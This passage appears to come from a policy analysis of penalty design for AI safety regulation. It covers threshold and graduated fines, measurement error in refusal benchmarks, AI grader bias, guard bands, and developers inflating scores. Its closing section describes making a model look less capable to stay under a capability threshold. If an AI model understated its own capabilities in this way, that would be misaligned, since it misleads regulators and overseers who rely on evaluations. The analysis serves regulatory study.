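Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024), in *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, propose a prize instead. The regulator bars every model below a threshold and pairs the others at random. The safer model in each pair earns its developer a bonus, such as a tax credit or faster approval. Each extra point of safety raises the chance of winning, so developers aim above the threshold. In the experiments, the auction raised compliance by more than 20% and participation by 15% compared with simpler rules. But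 the proposal assumes that the same spending buys every developer the same score. If costs differ as much as in the two-developer example, a high-cost developer might see little chance of winning and aim only for the threshold.

### Larger shortfalls at no extra cost

Once a developer owes the full threshold penalty, a larger shortfall doesn't increase what it owes. Suppose the high-cost developer reaches its 85% refusal rate partly through a filter that costs $15 million a year to run, and without the filter its model would refuse only 70%. The developer will pay the fixed $100 million fine either way, so it can switch off the filter and save $15 million. Under a penalty of $10 million per point, switching off the filter would add $150 million to the penalty.

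Economists call the missing incentive *marginal deterrence*, which exists when a worse offence carries a heavier expected penalty than a milder one. *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler, 1974) gives the example of a thief who would lose a hand for taking five dollars and so might as well take $5,000. Stigler concluded that the expected penalty must rise at least as fast as the offender's gain. A flat fine fails this test when a developer saves more money by doing less safety work.

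Stigler found the penalties in American economic regulation badly designed for deterrence. He suspected that regulators had borrowed two ideas from criminal law: that conviction is itself a large part of the punishment, and that guilt does not depend closely on the size of the offence. The first idea may apply to AI developers if customers avoid any model that publicly fails a safety test. A developer's losses would then jump at the standard even if the fine were graduated.

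Marginal deterrence can conflict with deterring small violations. Polinsky and Shavell note that penalties for minor offences may have to be quite low to leave room for heavier penalties for worse ones. Suppose the law limits any fine to $100 million. A fine of $95 million for a one-point shortfall would deter nearly every small failure, but a 20-point shortfall could then add only $5 million to the fine. A fine of $5 million per point would penalize each additional point up to 20, but many developers would then accept being a point or two short.

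A regulator can also create marginal deterrence by making detection more likely for worse offences. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of police putting more effort into catching kidnappers who kill their victims. A regulator that relied on spot checks could look hardest for the least safe models, so that the expected cost of even a flat fine would rise with the shortfall.

### Caps and limited assets

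If the fine is $10 million per point, with a legal maximum of $60 million, every shortfall of more than six points brings the same fine. A developer at 85% saves nothing by improving to 89%, as would also be true under a threshold penalty.

A cap on fines can remove a developer's incentive to spend on safety even if the cap is higher than the fine the developer would have paid. Without a cap, the high-cost developer spends $12.5 million on safety and pays a $75 million fine, for a total of $87.5 million. With an $80 million cap, the developer can spend nothing on safety and pay only $80 million. Lawmakers who saw only the $75 million fine might think the cap had no effect.

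Current caps are far lower than this. If California charged $10 million per point, a developer would reach the state's maximum of $1 million per violation at a shortfall of a tenth of a point. At the same rate, it would reach New York's $3 million maximum for repeat violations at three-tenths of a point. A lower rate would reach the maximum later but give a weaker incentive per point. The EU's cap leaves more room for graduated fines on large companies because it rises with turnover.

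Imperfect detection makes penalties reach a cap at a smaller shortfall. If the regulator tests only one model in four, it has to charge $40 million per point for the expected penalty to be $10 million per point. A developer would then reach an $80 million cap at a shortfall of two points.

A developer's assets also limit what it can pay. Polinsky and Shavell treat wealth as the upper limit on any fine and find that deterrence is too weak when the right fine would exceed it. A start-up with $60 million in assets is in much the same position as one whose fines are capped at $60 million. Lawyers call a company *judgment-proof* if it can't pay for the harm it causes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines whether the developers of the most advanced models will be judgment-proof. A large company could probably pay a fine of $100 million, but perhaps no company could pay for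 a catastrophe.

When fines can't be large enough, the state can threaten another sanction, such as prison, which Polinsky and Shavell discuss. For an AI developer, the threat might be an order to withdraw its model, which would also hurt the model's users. Such harmful sanctions suit a threshold better than a graduated schedule, because the regulator never has to impose them if every developer complies. Under a graduated schedule, developers with high compliance costs regularly fall short and are sanctioned. The threshold's advantage depends on developers being able to comply and on the regulator not mistakenly finding compliant developers in violation.

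### Harm that rises steeply

In the two-developer example, every point did the same harm. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) gives the best-known argument for a fixed limit when harm instead rises steeply past some level. One of its examples is the amount of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming. At that level, a little more pollution does much more damage than it would in a river that is much cleaner or already too dirty. Another example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Ordering a set number from each airline would be inefficient, but offering a price might bring too few planes and cause a disaster.

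Suppose that attackers give up on any model that refuses at least 90% of their requests, and that each point below 90% does $100 million of harm. A strict limit at 90% prevents all the harm and costs the low-cost developer $12.5 million and the high-cost developer $50 million. Now suppose that the regulator charges a single rate for every point below 95%. At $10 million per point, the high-cost developer stops at 87.5% and its model does $250 million of harm. The regulator has to charge $20 million per point to bring that developer up to 90%. The low-cost developer then goes to 95% and spends $37.5 million on the last five points, which prevent no harm. Even at this rate, the best available, spending and harm total $100 million, against $62.5 million under the limit.

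Weitzman derived a general formula for the advantage of a price over a limit when the regulator is unsure of a company's costs. In the terms used here, it is

Δ = σ²(k − s) / 2k²

where σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about the cost of another point, k is how fast that cost rises as the developer improves, and s is how fast the harm per point rises as the shortfall grows. A positive Δ favours the price and a negative one the limit. The price is better when costs rise faster than harm (k > s), and the limit is better when harm rises faster. If each point does the same harm, s is zero and the price always wins. If the regulator knows the costs exactly, σ² is zero and the two do equally well. The formula is an approximation, and it assumes that the regulator's error is the same for every point, which isn't quite true of the two developers.

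The case for a price is usually stronger when there are more developers. Weitzman shows that if their costs are fairly independent, a price leads those with low costs to do more of the work. This helps when harm depends on the total, as it often does with air pollution. It helps much less if attackers can choose among models, because they will pick the least safe one, and extra safety in the others does not make up for it.

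Kaplow and Shavell object that Weitzman compares a limit only with a single fixed rate, when a regulator can let the rate vary with the harm. In the example of the attackers, the regulator could charge nothing down to 90% and $100 million for each point below that. Both developers would then stop at exactly 90%, as they would under the limit. Kaplow and Shavell also point out that a strict limit is itself a schedule, with a charge of zero on one side and a prohibitive charge on the other. That extreme shape is unlikely to be the best match for the harm.

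Weitzman acknowledged that a full schedule or a two-tier price might do better than a single price or a single limit. He left them out because single prices and limits are familiar and easy to understand, and because complicated rules have drawbacks of their own. Kaplow and Shavell reply that taxpayers already cope with varying income tax rates and can look up what they owe in a table.

Rising harm is also a reason to increase the penalty rate with the size of the violation. Raskolnikov notes that some tax penalties take a larger percentage of larger underpayments, and knows of no work that analyses or justifies this. For a safety score, the justification would be that the tenth point of shortfall does more harm than the first. If harm rises so steeply that no developer would pay a penalty rate that matches it, the graduated penalty has the same effect as a fixed limit.

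## How measurement error changes the incentives

A test measures a model's true score with some error, so a developer close to the standard can't be sure of passing. Near the standard, this uncertainty makes the expected threshold penalty change gradually with the true score instead of jumping, and it makes a graduated penalty slightly weaker. The effects depend on the size of the error and on whether it is random or biased in one direction. A regulator can reduce random error by adding questions to the test, but this doesn't reduce bias.

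### The expected penalty

Let a be the developer's true score, S the standard, and σ the standard deviation of the measurement error, all in points. If the error follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution centred on zero, the expected threshold penalty is

F × Φ((S − a)/σ)

where Φ gives the probability that the measured score falls below the standard. The marginal incentive is the slope of this curve:

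(F/σ) × φ((S − a)/σ)

where φ is the height of the bell curve at that distance from its centre.

Suppose F is $100 million, as in the two-developer example, and σ is 1.26 points, its value on a 300-question test for a model that truly refuses 95%. A developer at the standard reduces its expected fine at a rate of about $32 million per point of improvement. The rate is $9 million at 93% and about $12,000 at 90%. A developer at 85% still has practically no reason to improve a little.

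The curve is symmetrical, so a developer at 97% also gains $9 million per point. With exact scores it would gain nothing.

### A test of 300 questions

Suppose a regulator asks a model 300 dangerous questions, the smallest sample China allows, and passes it if it refuses at least 285 (95%). If the questions are a random sample of dangerous requests, the number of refusals follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 300 tosses of a weighted coin. The table shows the chance of passing for models with different true refusal rates, on this test and on larger ones with the same 95% threshold.

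| Questions | 93% | 94% | 95% | 96% | 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10% | 28% | 57% | 85% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 10% | 54% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | under 0.001% | 1% | 52% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |

On the smallest test, a model two points below the standard gets a false pass one time in ten. A model exactly at the standard gets a false fail 43% of the time. (It passes slightly more than half the time because a score of exactly 285 counts as a pass.)

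Increasing the number of questions tenfold, to 3,000, cuts σ by a factor of about three, from 1.26 points to 0.40. This nearly eliminates errors for models a full point from the standard, but doesn't reduce them for a model exactly at it. It also concentrates the marginal incentive near the standard, where it rises to about $100 million per point, while a developer at 93% has almost no incentive to improve.

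A developer that can retake the test is much more likely to pass. With three independent attempts, the 93% model has a 28% chance of passing at least once, and with seven the chance is above 50%. The regulator can prevent this by counting every attempt. If it pools the three tests into a single 900-question test, the model's chance of passing drops below 1%.

### A graduated penalty on the same test

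Under a graduated penalty, the developer pays for its measured shortfall, which averages

(S − a) × Φ((S − a)/σ) + σ × φ((S − a)/σ)

For a developer exactly at the standard, the first term is zero and the second is about 0.4σ, or half a point on the 300-question test. The second term is positive because measurement error can raise the developer's penalty but can't reduce it below zero.

The next table compares expected penalties under this test with those under a perfect one. The fixed fine is $100 million and the graduated rate is $10 million per point.

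| True refusal rate | Threshold, exact | Threshold, 300 questions | Graduated, exact | Graduated, 300 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | $100m | $89.7m | $20m | $20.5m |
| 95% | 0 | $43.2m | 0 | $5.0m |
| 97% | 0 | $2.0m | 0 | $0.1m |

A compliant developer with an unlucky test result pays much less under the graduated penalty. If a 95% model happens to refuse only 284 questions, its developer pays about $3 million instead of $100 million. But developers still have an incentive to retest. If the developer of the 93% model could submit the best of three results, its expected graduated penalty would fall from $20.5 million to roughly $9 million.

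The error also weakens the graduated incentive near the standard. A developer saves t by gaining one more point only if its measured score falls short of the standard, so the marginal incentive is t × Φ((S − a)/σ). This is close to the full $10 million for a developer well below 95%, but only half that for a developer at 95%.

### Over-compliance and under-compliance

Calfee and Craswell (1985) showed in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* that uncertainty can make companies take either too much care or too little. In their main model, a company doesn't know where a court will set the standard. Error in measuring the company's conduct has the same kind of effect on its incentives.

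Uncertainty has two opposing effects. A company that might escape the penalty gains less from reducing harm, which encourages under-compliance. But extra care lowers the chance of paying any penalty, which encourages over-compliance.

Consider a penalty that jumps to P as soon as a company violates the standard and then rises with the harm. Let q be the chance that a company at the ideal score pays it, g the amount by which one more point lowers that chance, and h the harm that one more point prevents. The company over-complies if

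g × P > (1 − q) × h

and under-complies if the inequality runs the other way. A large jump therefore favours over-compliance. Large errors favour under-compliance because they make g small, so that one more point hardly changes the odds.

A graduated penalty starts from zero, so P is zero and the only possible distortion is under-compliance. At $10 million per point, the low-cost developer in the two-developer example stops at about 93.6% on the 300-question test instead of reaching 95%.

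Under the fixed fine of $100 million, the same developer over-complies if σ is 1.26 points at every score. It aims for nearly 97%, spends almost $70 million instead of $50 million, and still fails about 8% of the time. If σ is 5 points, the developer stops at about 88% because the expected reduction in fines doesn't justify the cost of improving further. The high-cost developer stays at or near 85% in both cases.

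Calfee and Craswell show that uncertainty can distort behaviour even when it is centred on the ideal standard and errors are equally likely in either direction. When the penalty equals the harm, under-compliance is most likely if the ideal level of risk is close to zero, because a company that just misses the standard then pays very little. This could apply to a 99.9% standard for the most dangerous requests. Companies that dislike risk are more inclined to over-comply.

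Their paper also shows how to adjust a graduated penalty. The regulator can multiply the rate by 1/q. Since q is about a half for a developer at the standard, doubling the rate to $20 million per point brings the low-cost developer back to 95%. Alternatively, the regulator can keep the $10 million rate and start the penalty with a jump of (1 − q) × h/g, about $16 million here.

For a fixed fine, the corresponding formula is h/g, which gives about $32 million. A fine of that size makes a score of 95% cheaper only than scores close to it. The low-cost developer would have to spend $50 million to reach 95%, so it would stay at 85% and pay the fine. The formula therefore works only for developers already near the standard.

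Another remedy is for the regulator to pay developers for exceeding the standard at the same rate it charges them for missing it. Good and bad luck then cancel out, so measurement error has no effect on a developer that cares only about its average payment. Calfee and Craswell note that in an ordinary legal system this would mean bringing every defendant to court. That requirement would be less of a problem for a regulator that already tests every model.

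### The case for some uncertainty

Uncertainty can also correct a fault of uniform standards, which require too little of companies with low costs and too much of those with high costs. *Differentiation Through Legal Uncertainty* (Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci, 2024) shows that random error removes the sharp drop in the incentive at the threshold, so each company chooses a level of care based on its own costs.

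In their numerical example, an average company's ideal level of care is 1, and the law sets the standard there. With no error, every company whose costs are up to four times the average chooses exactly 1. When the error has a standard deviation of 1, companies' choices follow their individual ideals fairly closely. When it is 3, all companies take far too little care. As the error grows from zero, the total cost of accidents and precautions therefore rises at first, then falls almost to the lowest possible level, then rises again.

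This is a weak argument for keeping AI safety tests noisy. The error that helped most in the example was about as large as the standard itself, and smaller errors initially made things worse. The companies in the model also pay for the harm they do whenever they violate the standard, which gives those far below it a reason to improve that a flat fine would not. A graduated penalty already adapts to developers' costs without random punishment. The argument matters more when the regulator can't estimate the harm well enough to choose a penalty rate.

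Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci describe a second benefit that applies only to vague standards. A developer that must use "reasonable" safeguards but doesn't know what is reasonable for others will judge partly from its own costs. Developers with low costs then expect a stricter standard and do more. A published pass mark of 95% removes this effect. Self-serving developers could also reverse it by persuading themselves that whatever suits them is reasonable.

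By contrast, Raskolnikov (2017), in *Probabilistic Compliance*, finds that less uncertainty tends to lead to more compliant behaviour and to leave companies better off.

Who is hurt by uncertainty depends on the form of the sanction. In *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Scott Baker and Alex Raskolnikov explain that uncertainty hurts companies when sanctions are graduated or when regulators pursue the worst violations first. A company gains nothing by passing comfortably but loses more by failing badly, so a wider spread of possible results raises its expected penalty. They cite a survey of 2,580 businesses in 35 jurisdictions, in which three quarters of the businesses said they would pay higher taxes in return for clearer rules on tax planning.

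Measurement error can help a mediocre company that needs advance approval from a cautious regulator. If approval requires a result clearly above the standard, the company would fail a perfect test but might pass a noisy one by luck. Uncertainty unrelated to a company's own conduct, such as a change in the number of inspectors, neither helps nor hurts a company that cares only about average outcomes.

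In the expected penalties above, measurement error under the threshold penalty shifts part of the burden from violators to companies that comply. The developer at 93% saves about $10 million, while the one at 95% pays $43 million that it should not owe. Under the graduated penalty, error makes every developer near the line pay only slightly more.

### Sampling error and bias

The 300-question calculation covers only sampling error, which comes from the choice of questions and the randomness of the model's answers. Sampling error is as likely to raise a score as to lower it, and it shrinks as the test grows. Bias shifts scores in the same direction every time, so a larger test makes the score more precise but does not remove the bias.

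Even the sampling error may be larger than the calculation suggests. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of statistical guidance from the US standards institute, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on all similar questions. A regulator concerned with real misuse needs to know the accuracy on all similar questions, which has a wider margin of error because the test contains only some of them.

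Similar questions also carry less information than unrelated ones. A model that refuses one question about making a particular poison will probably refuse nine rewordings of it. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard correction, a *design effect* of

1 + (average number of questions per group − 1) × correlation within groups

Dividing the number of questions by this figure gives the equivalent number of independent questions. If 300 questions came in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect would be 1.9 and the test would be equivalent to about 158 independent questions. The 93% model's chance of passing would then rise from 10% to roughly 18%. The paper measured design effects for comparisons between models on a large knowledge test. The median was 1.88, but the design effect for one pair of models was 31.5. Adding questions on the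 same topics helps little, so the regulator needs more topics.

Models also give different answers to the same question. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, with different settings and random seeds. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests did not get the same verdict (refusal, partial help or full help) every time. Much of this variation averages out over a whole test. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) found that 1.0% to 4.3% of verdicts changed from one run to the next, and that the changes nearly cancelled out.

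The definition of a refusal can affect a model's measured refusal rate more than sampling error does. One of Larsen's models, Llama 3.1 8B, fully refused 83.1% of the time, gave partial help 10.9% of the time and fully complied 5.9% of the time. Its refusal rate is 94% if partial help counts as a refusal and 83% if it doesn't. A second AI grader classified 79.3% of the same answers as full refusals.

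AI graders, which are language models that classify other models' answers, can be biased as well. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that process audio, people checked an AI grader's verdicts on 500 answers. The grader had labeled 43 safe answers unsafe but only 3 unsafe answers safe, so it rated 54.8% of the answers safe, compared with 62.8% for the human reviewers. Under a graduated penalty of $10 million per point, that eight-point error would add $80 million to a developer's penalty if both figures were below the standard.

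Small changes in the grader's instructions can also shift scores a lot. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions of the same instructions and gave them to one grader, which judged six models' answers to 400 harmful requests. The measured rate of harmful answers from DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the version.

If a rule had required 95% of answers to be harmless, three of the six models would have passed under some wordings and failed under others. Claude Sonnet 4.6's share of harmful answers ranged from 4.8% to 21.9% depending on the wording. With a penalty of $10 million for each percentage point above 5%, its developer could have owed anywhere from nothing to $169 million. A graduated penalty therefore offers little protection against measurement errors this large.

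Zhang didn't compare the verdicts with human judgements, so the experiment doesn't show which wording was right. The range was also much smaller for the most dangerous subjects, at 4.3 points for chemical and biological requests and 3.5 for cybercrime, compared with 39.6 for copyright. A regulator could make results repeatable by requiring a single wording, but it could not correct any remaining bias just by moving the pass mark. Rewording changed GPT-4.1's score by only 2.1 points and DeepSeek's by 24.2, so the same adjustment would not suit both.

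Needless refusals seem easier to measure than harmful answers. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found a correlation of 0.990 between graders' results for needless refusals, but only 0.356 for harmful answers. The graders disagreed mainly about answers that mixed warnings with some help. AI graders are least reliable when people try to trick the model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that their accuracy in such cases was close to chance in an audit with human-checked labels.

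A test can also accurately measure a model's behavior under conditions that differ from those of actual use. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six leading models both alone and inside larger programs that break up tasks and combine the results. One such program lowered average measured safety by 7.3 points. On one benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Changing questions from multiple choice to open-ended, which also changed the grading method, moved scores by about 5 to 20 points. Gringras concludes that a single combined safety score is too unreliable a basis for deciding whether a developer may release a model.

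Refusal tests usually ask each question once, but attackers can ask again. For requests that Larsen's models fully answered at least once, the median expected number of tries was two. A model with a high refusal rate may therefore give much less protection than its score suggests.

Repeating a biased grading does little to improve it. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten verdicts from the same AI grader were worth only one to two independent verdicts on a test of answer checking. For the grader that repeated itself most, ten verdicts were worth 1.116 independent ones, and 20 were worth 1.123.

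Checking the AI grader against human grades works better. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends having people grade a subset of the answers, using the difference between their grades and the AI grader's to correct its overall score, and including the uncertainty of that correction in the margin of error. If the 500 answers in the audio study had been a random sample, the correction would have been eight points with a standard error of about 1.3. This method replaces a bias of unknown size with a sampling error, which more human grading can reduce.

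A regulator needs to treat a grader's refusals separately from its verdicts. *JudgeSense* (2026) reports that one AI grader refused to judge a quarter of the items in one task, while another judged them all. Dropping the refused items could bias the score, because graders are more likely to refuse sensitive material.

### Guard bands and the burden of doubt

Engineers deal with measurement error near a limit by using a *guard band*, a margin between the legal standard and the measured score needed to pass. The international committee that writes guidance on measurement, JCGM (2012), gives the probability that an item truly meets a minimum standard as

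Φ((m − S)/u)

where m is the measured value and u is its standard uncertainty, the standard deviation of the possible errors. The formula assumes normal errors and little prior knowledge about the item. To be 95% sure, the measured value must exceed the standard by 1.64u, and to be 99% sure, by 2.33u.

On the 300-question test, 1.64u is about two percentage points, so a regulator that wants strong evidence of compliance would require at least 292 refusals. A regulator that wants strong evidence of a violation would put the guard band on the other side of the threshold and penalise only models with fewer than 279 refusals.

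| Refusals needed to pass | 93% model passes | 95% model passes | 97% model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 279 | 56% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 285 | 10% | 57% | 98% |
| 292 | 0.1% | 3% | 45% |

ISO/IEC (2012) calls the risk of a false pass the consumer's risk and the risk of a false fail the producer's risk. For a given test, a guard band reduces one of these risks but increases the other. With the mark at 292, a developer two points above the standard fails more than half the time. Testing companies such as TÜV Rheinland call a rule with no guard band "shared risk", because a result exactly on the limit has up to a 50% chance of being wrong.

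Which side of the limit the guard band should go on depends on which mistake does more damage. LabRulez's *Use of uncertainty in compliance* describes guidance for chemists with an example of each. A test of nickel in steel protects against wrongly accepting a batch, while a test for a banned substance protects against wrongly rejecting a sample. Vehicle regulators similarly allow carmakers a margin in road emissions tests, and the Basel backtest of banks' risk models has a middle zone for results that bad luck could explain.

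For AI, the burden of proof should probably differ between permission to release a model and a fine. If a false pass could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer should have to show that its model meets the standard, even if this delays some safe models. A fine punishes the developer after the event, so it seems fairer to require strong evidence of a violation. A regulator could block the release of models with fewer than 292 refusals, fine developers only below 279, and ask for more testing in between.

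Making the developer bear the measurement uncertainty also gives it a reason to pay for a better test, because using 3,000 questions shrinks the guard band from two points to about 0.65. But a strict guard band combined with a flat fine can discourage improvement. To reliably meet a pass mark of 292, the low-cost developer would have to reach about 98.5% and spend $91 million. If its costs were slightly higher, it would do better to pay the $100 million fine and make no improvement.

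A guard band has a milder effect under a graduated penalty. Calfee and Craswell show that when the penalty starts from zero, moving the standard changes behaviour by less than the size of the move. If the regulator started charging at 97% instead of 95%, the low-cost developer would raise its true score from about 93.6% to 94.7%.

A guard band cannot fix a very inaccurate test. If doubts about the grader and the test conditions raise u to 5 points, being 95% sure that a model meets the threshold requires a margin of 8.2 points. The model would then have to score 103.2%, which is impossible even if it refuses every question.

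## Manipulating scores near a threshold

A developer can deliberately raise a model's safety score without making the model any safer. It could train the model on the test questions, submit a version with stricter filters than customers will get, or repeat the test until it gets a lucky result. The gain depends on the penalty schedule and on how far the model is from the threshold.

### What a false point is worth

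Suppose again that the standard is 95% and the fine is either a fixed $100 million or $10 million per point below the standard. A developer at 94% that inflates its score by one point saves $100 million under the fixed fine and $10 million under the rate. A developer at 85% that does the same still fails, so it saves nothing under the fixed fine, but it saves $10 million under the rate. A threshold therefore concentrates the incentive to inflate scores just below the standard, while a graduated penalty makes that incentive much smaller there but extends it to every developer below the standard.

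Faking also has a cost, mainly the risk of exposure, which probably grows with the size of the lie. Suppose f false points cost a developer 2.5f² million dollars in expected penalties and lost trust, and ten developers have true scores of 85%, 86% and so on up to 94%. For simplicity, none of them improves its score honestly.

| True score | False points under the fixed fine | False points at $10m per point |
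|---|---|---|
| 94% | 1 | 1 |
| 93% | 2 | 2 |
| 91% | 4 | 2 |
| 89% | 6 | 2 |
| 88% | 0 | 2 |
| 85% | 0 | 2 |

Under the fixed fine, a developer fakes either its whole shortfall or nothing, and faking saves money for shortfalls of up to six points. Under the rate, a developer stops at two false points because further points would cost more than they save. The ten developers fake about the same amount in total, 21 points under the fine and 19 under the rate. But under the fine, six failing models pass, including one that refuses only 89% of dangerous requests, and the state loses $600 million of the $1 billion it is owed. Under the rate, it loses $190 million of $550 million.

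The difference is larger if even slight faking carries some risk. Suppose a routine audit adds $15 million to the expected cost of faking, however few points a developer fakes. Under the rate, nobody fakes any more, because two false points gained a developer only $10 million after costs without the audit. Under the fixed fine, five of the ten developers still fake a passing score.

### Straight lines and gameable data

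*Paying People to Lie* (Jensen 2003) describes the same problem in company bonuses. A manager who earns a bonus for reaching a sales target has a reason to bring next year's sales forward if the target is close, and to push sales into next year if it is out of reach. Jensen's remedy was to make pay rise in a straight line with sales, with no targets, jumps or caps. Every sale then adds the same amount to the manager's pay whenever it is booked, so the manager gains nothing by moving sales between years.

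A developer with several models could make similar moves under a threshold penalty, such as taking safety staff off a model that will fail anyway and putting them on one that is a point short. Under a graduated penalty, a point reduces the penalty equally on either model. But unlike Jensen's linear pay, the graduated penalty stops at the standard, so a developer can still gain by shifting effort from a model above it, at 97%, to one below it, at 93%. Jensen went too far in claiming that linear pay gives people no incentive to lie. It removes the reason to move results around, but an invented sale still pays at the full rate, and a false point still reduces a graduated penalty as much as a real one.

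*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2022) models a company's score as its natural score plus points gained by gaming. Companies game more when a decision depends more heavily on the score. If they all gamed equally, the decision-maker could subtract the same amount from each score. But some are better at gaming than others, so the score partly measures skill at gaming.

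A simple version of the model shows how much this matters. Suppose that, if the regulator gave the score full weight, differences in gaming would spread the scores as widely as real differences in safety do, and that the two are unrelated. With a weight of w, the regulator's average squared error, as a share of the true variation in safety, is

(1 − w)² + w⁴

At full weight (w = 1), the error is 1, which is no better than ignoring the scores. The best weight is about 0.59, which cuts the error to 0.29. A regulator that chose the weight only after seeing the scores would end up with a weight of about 0.68, because by then the gaming has happened and the scores are still informative. Frankel and Kartik therefore conclude that a decision-maker should commit in advance to give gameable data less weight than the data alone would justify.

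For a graduated penalty, this means a lower rate per point. A lower rate also weakens the incentive for honest improvement. Their model leaves out this effect because it considers only how accurately the decision-maker judges each company. A threshold goes against their advice where gaming is easiest, because near the line a tiny difference in the score determines whether a company pays the whole fine.

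### Carmakers and the Gas Guzzler Tax

*Bunching* is an excess of measured scores just on the favourable side of a threshold. To detect it, researchers count the scores just above and just below the threshold. If companies can't control their scores precisely, the two counts should be about equal. Researchers can then fit a smooth curve to the scores further from the threshold to estimate what the counts would have been without the rule, and check whether products not covered by the rule show the same pattern.

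*Car Notches* (Sallee and Slemrod, 2010) looks for this manipulation under the US Gas Guzzler Tax, a stepped tax on cars with low fuel economy. A car rated at 14.5 miles per gallon owes $4,500, and one rated at 14.4 owes $5,400. From 1991 to 2009, every cut-off in the schedule fell at a rating ending in .5. Of the 1,221 taxed models in that period, 150 had ratings ending in .5, just good enough for the lower tax, and 99 had ratings ending in .4. A split this lopsided would occur by chance with a probability of about 0.0007, and fitting a curve to the other ratings hardly changed that probability.

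Cars too efficient to owe the tax did not bunch at .5, and neither did light trucks, which are exempt. Models with higher sales were more likely to be on the favourable side, as expected if each adjustment has a fixed cost. The bunching was strongest at 22.5 miles per gallon, where the tax disappears. The curve predicted that 57% of the cars within one mile per gallon of that line would be above it, but 82% were. Crossing this line saves $1,000, more than most of the other steps, and Sallee and Slemrod suggest that manufacturers also wanted to avoid the stigma of selling an official gas guzzler.

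Carmakers could also react quickly. In March 2007, Canada unexpectedly introduced a stepped scheme of taxes and rebates, after carmakers had already designed and rated that year's cars. Sallee and Slemrod looked at models that were close to a better bracket in 2007 and whose ratings changed the next year. Of these, 26 landed just inside the better bracket and only 3 landed just outside it.

None of this proves cheating, because carmakers can make late changes that really save fuel, such as lighter parts, different tyres, low-friction lubricants or panels that smooth the airflow under the car. Repeating the test and keeping the best result would not have worked well, because US rules require manufacturers to report every valid test and average the results. If AI developers honestly improved just enough to meet a standard, their scores would bunch there too.

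But even honest adjustments can waste money. The tax averages about $800 per mile per gallon, and Sallee and Slemrod assumed that the harm from wasted fuel is the same. A car whose rating ends in .4 saves a full step of tax by gaining a tenth of a mile per gallon, or $8,000 per mile per gallon, while a car at .5 saves nothing from the same improvement. Some manufacturers therefore spent far more on a small change than it was worth to the public, and others skipped changes that would have been worthwhile. These late adjustments caused an estimated net loss to society of $10.50 per car, compared with a gain of $2.70 under a smooth tax. The estimate doesn't count any benefit from the stepped tax being simpler.

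Carmakers bunched their ratings just above cutoffs even when no tax depended on them. Fuel economy labels in the US show whole numbers, so a car at 29.5 gets a 30 and a car at 29.4 gets a 29. Among ratings next to a rounding point, 791 of 1,424 for highway driving and 742 of 1,382 for city driving were on the side that rounds up. A regulator that published safety grades for AI models, such as A, B and C, would probably create the same incentive at each boundary, even without fines.

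### Finnish drivers and the 20 km/h line

People don't always respond to a threshold. In Finland, a driver caught at up to 20 km/h over the speed limit pays a fixed fine of at most €200. Above that, the fine depends on income and has no upper limit. In 2019, the ice hockey player Rasmus Ristolainen had to pay €120,680. For a typical driver in the top quarter of incomes, crossing the threshold raises the fine by about €500.

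Kaila (2026), in *How Do People React to Income-Based Fines?*, found no bunching of speeds just below the threshold. The data included police camera tickets linked to drivers' tax records, and speeds from about 500 roadside stations that record every passing car. The distribution of speeds was smooth at the threshold, even for drivers with high incomes.

Drivers might not understand the fines, or they might understand them but find it too much trouble to control their speed that closely. Kaila separated these explanations by looking at what drivers did after a ticket. A driver who already knew the schedule would learn nothing from a larger fine. But drivers just above the line, who paid about €200 more on average than those just below it, were about 15% less likely to reoffend in the next six months, though the effect faded within a year. The difference suggests that the drivers had misunderstood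 the schedule, perhaps by assuming that fines rise steadily with speed. Earlier research did find drivers bunching below the speeds where fines jump in Germany, where the fines are stable and the same for everyone.

### Which case AI developers resemble

AI developers are much more like carmakers than like Finnish drivers, who have to guess at the schedule, the error in the speedometer and the allowance the police subtract. A developer's lawyers can read the schedule, and its engineers can measure the score thousands of times before the official test. They can then adjust the score in small steps by changing the model's training, its instructions or the filters around it.

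Developers can also test many versions of a model in-house and submit one that passes. Suppose 20 versions each truly refuse 93% of dangerous requests, so that each has, as calculated earlier, a 10% chance of passing a 300-question test. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 88%. This works only if the official test uses the same questions as the in-house test, because the chosen version has only a 10% chance of passing on new questions.

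Choosing among versions already happens. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on a popular public ranking before releasing Llama 4, when only its reputation was at stake, not a fine. Large companies have also worked around rules in better-established fields, as carmakers did with laboratory CO2 tests and large banks do with year-end adjustments.

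A regulator would struggle to detect bunching by AI developers because there are so few advanced models. Sallee and Slemrod had 249 car ratings right next to a cut-off. If only 20 models were that close and 12 passed, the same 60% share as for the cars, the result would be weak evidence of bunching, since chance alone produces 12 or more passes a quarter of the time. At least 15 would have to pass to bring that probability down to about 2%. Giving each model a second, secret test would be more informative, because a score that came from gaming should drop on new questions.

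### Looking weak at a capability threshold

A developer whose model is just above a capability threshold gains by making it look less capable. If crossing the threshold requires $100 million of extra safeguards, understating the model's score by one point can save the developer $100 million. Crossing may cost much more if the developer has to delay a release while competitors go ahead.

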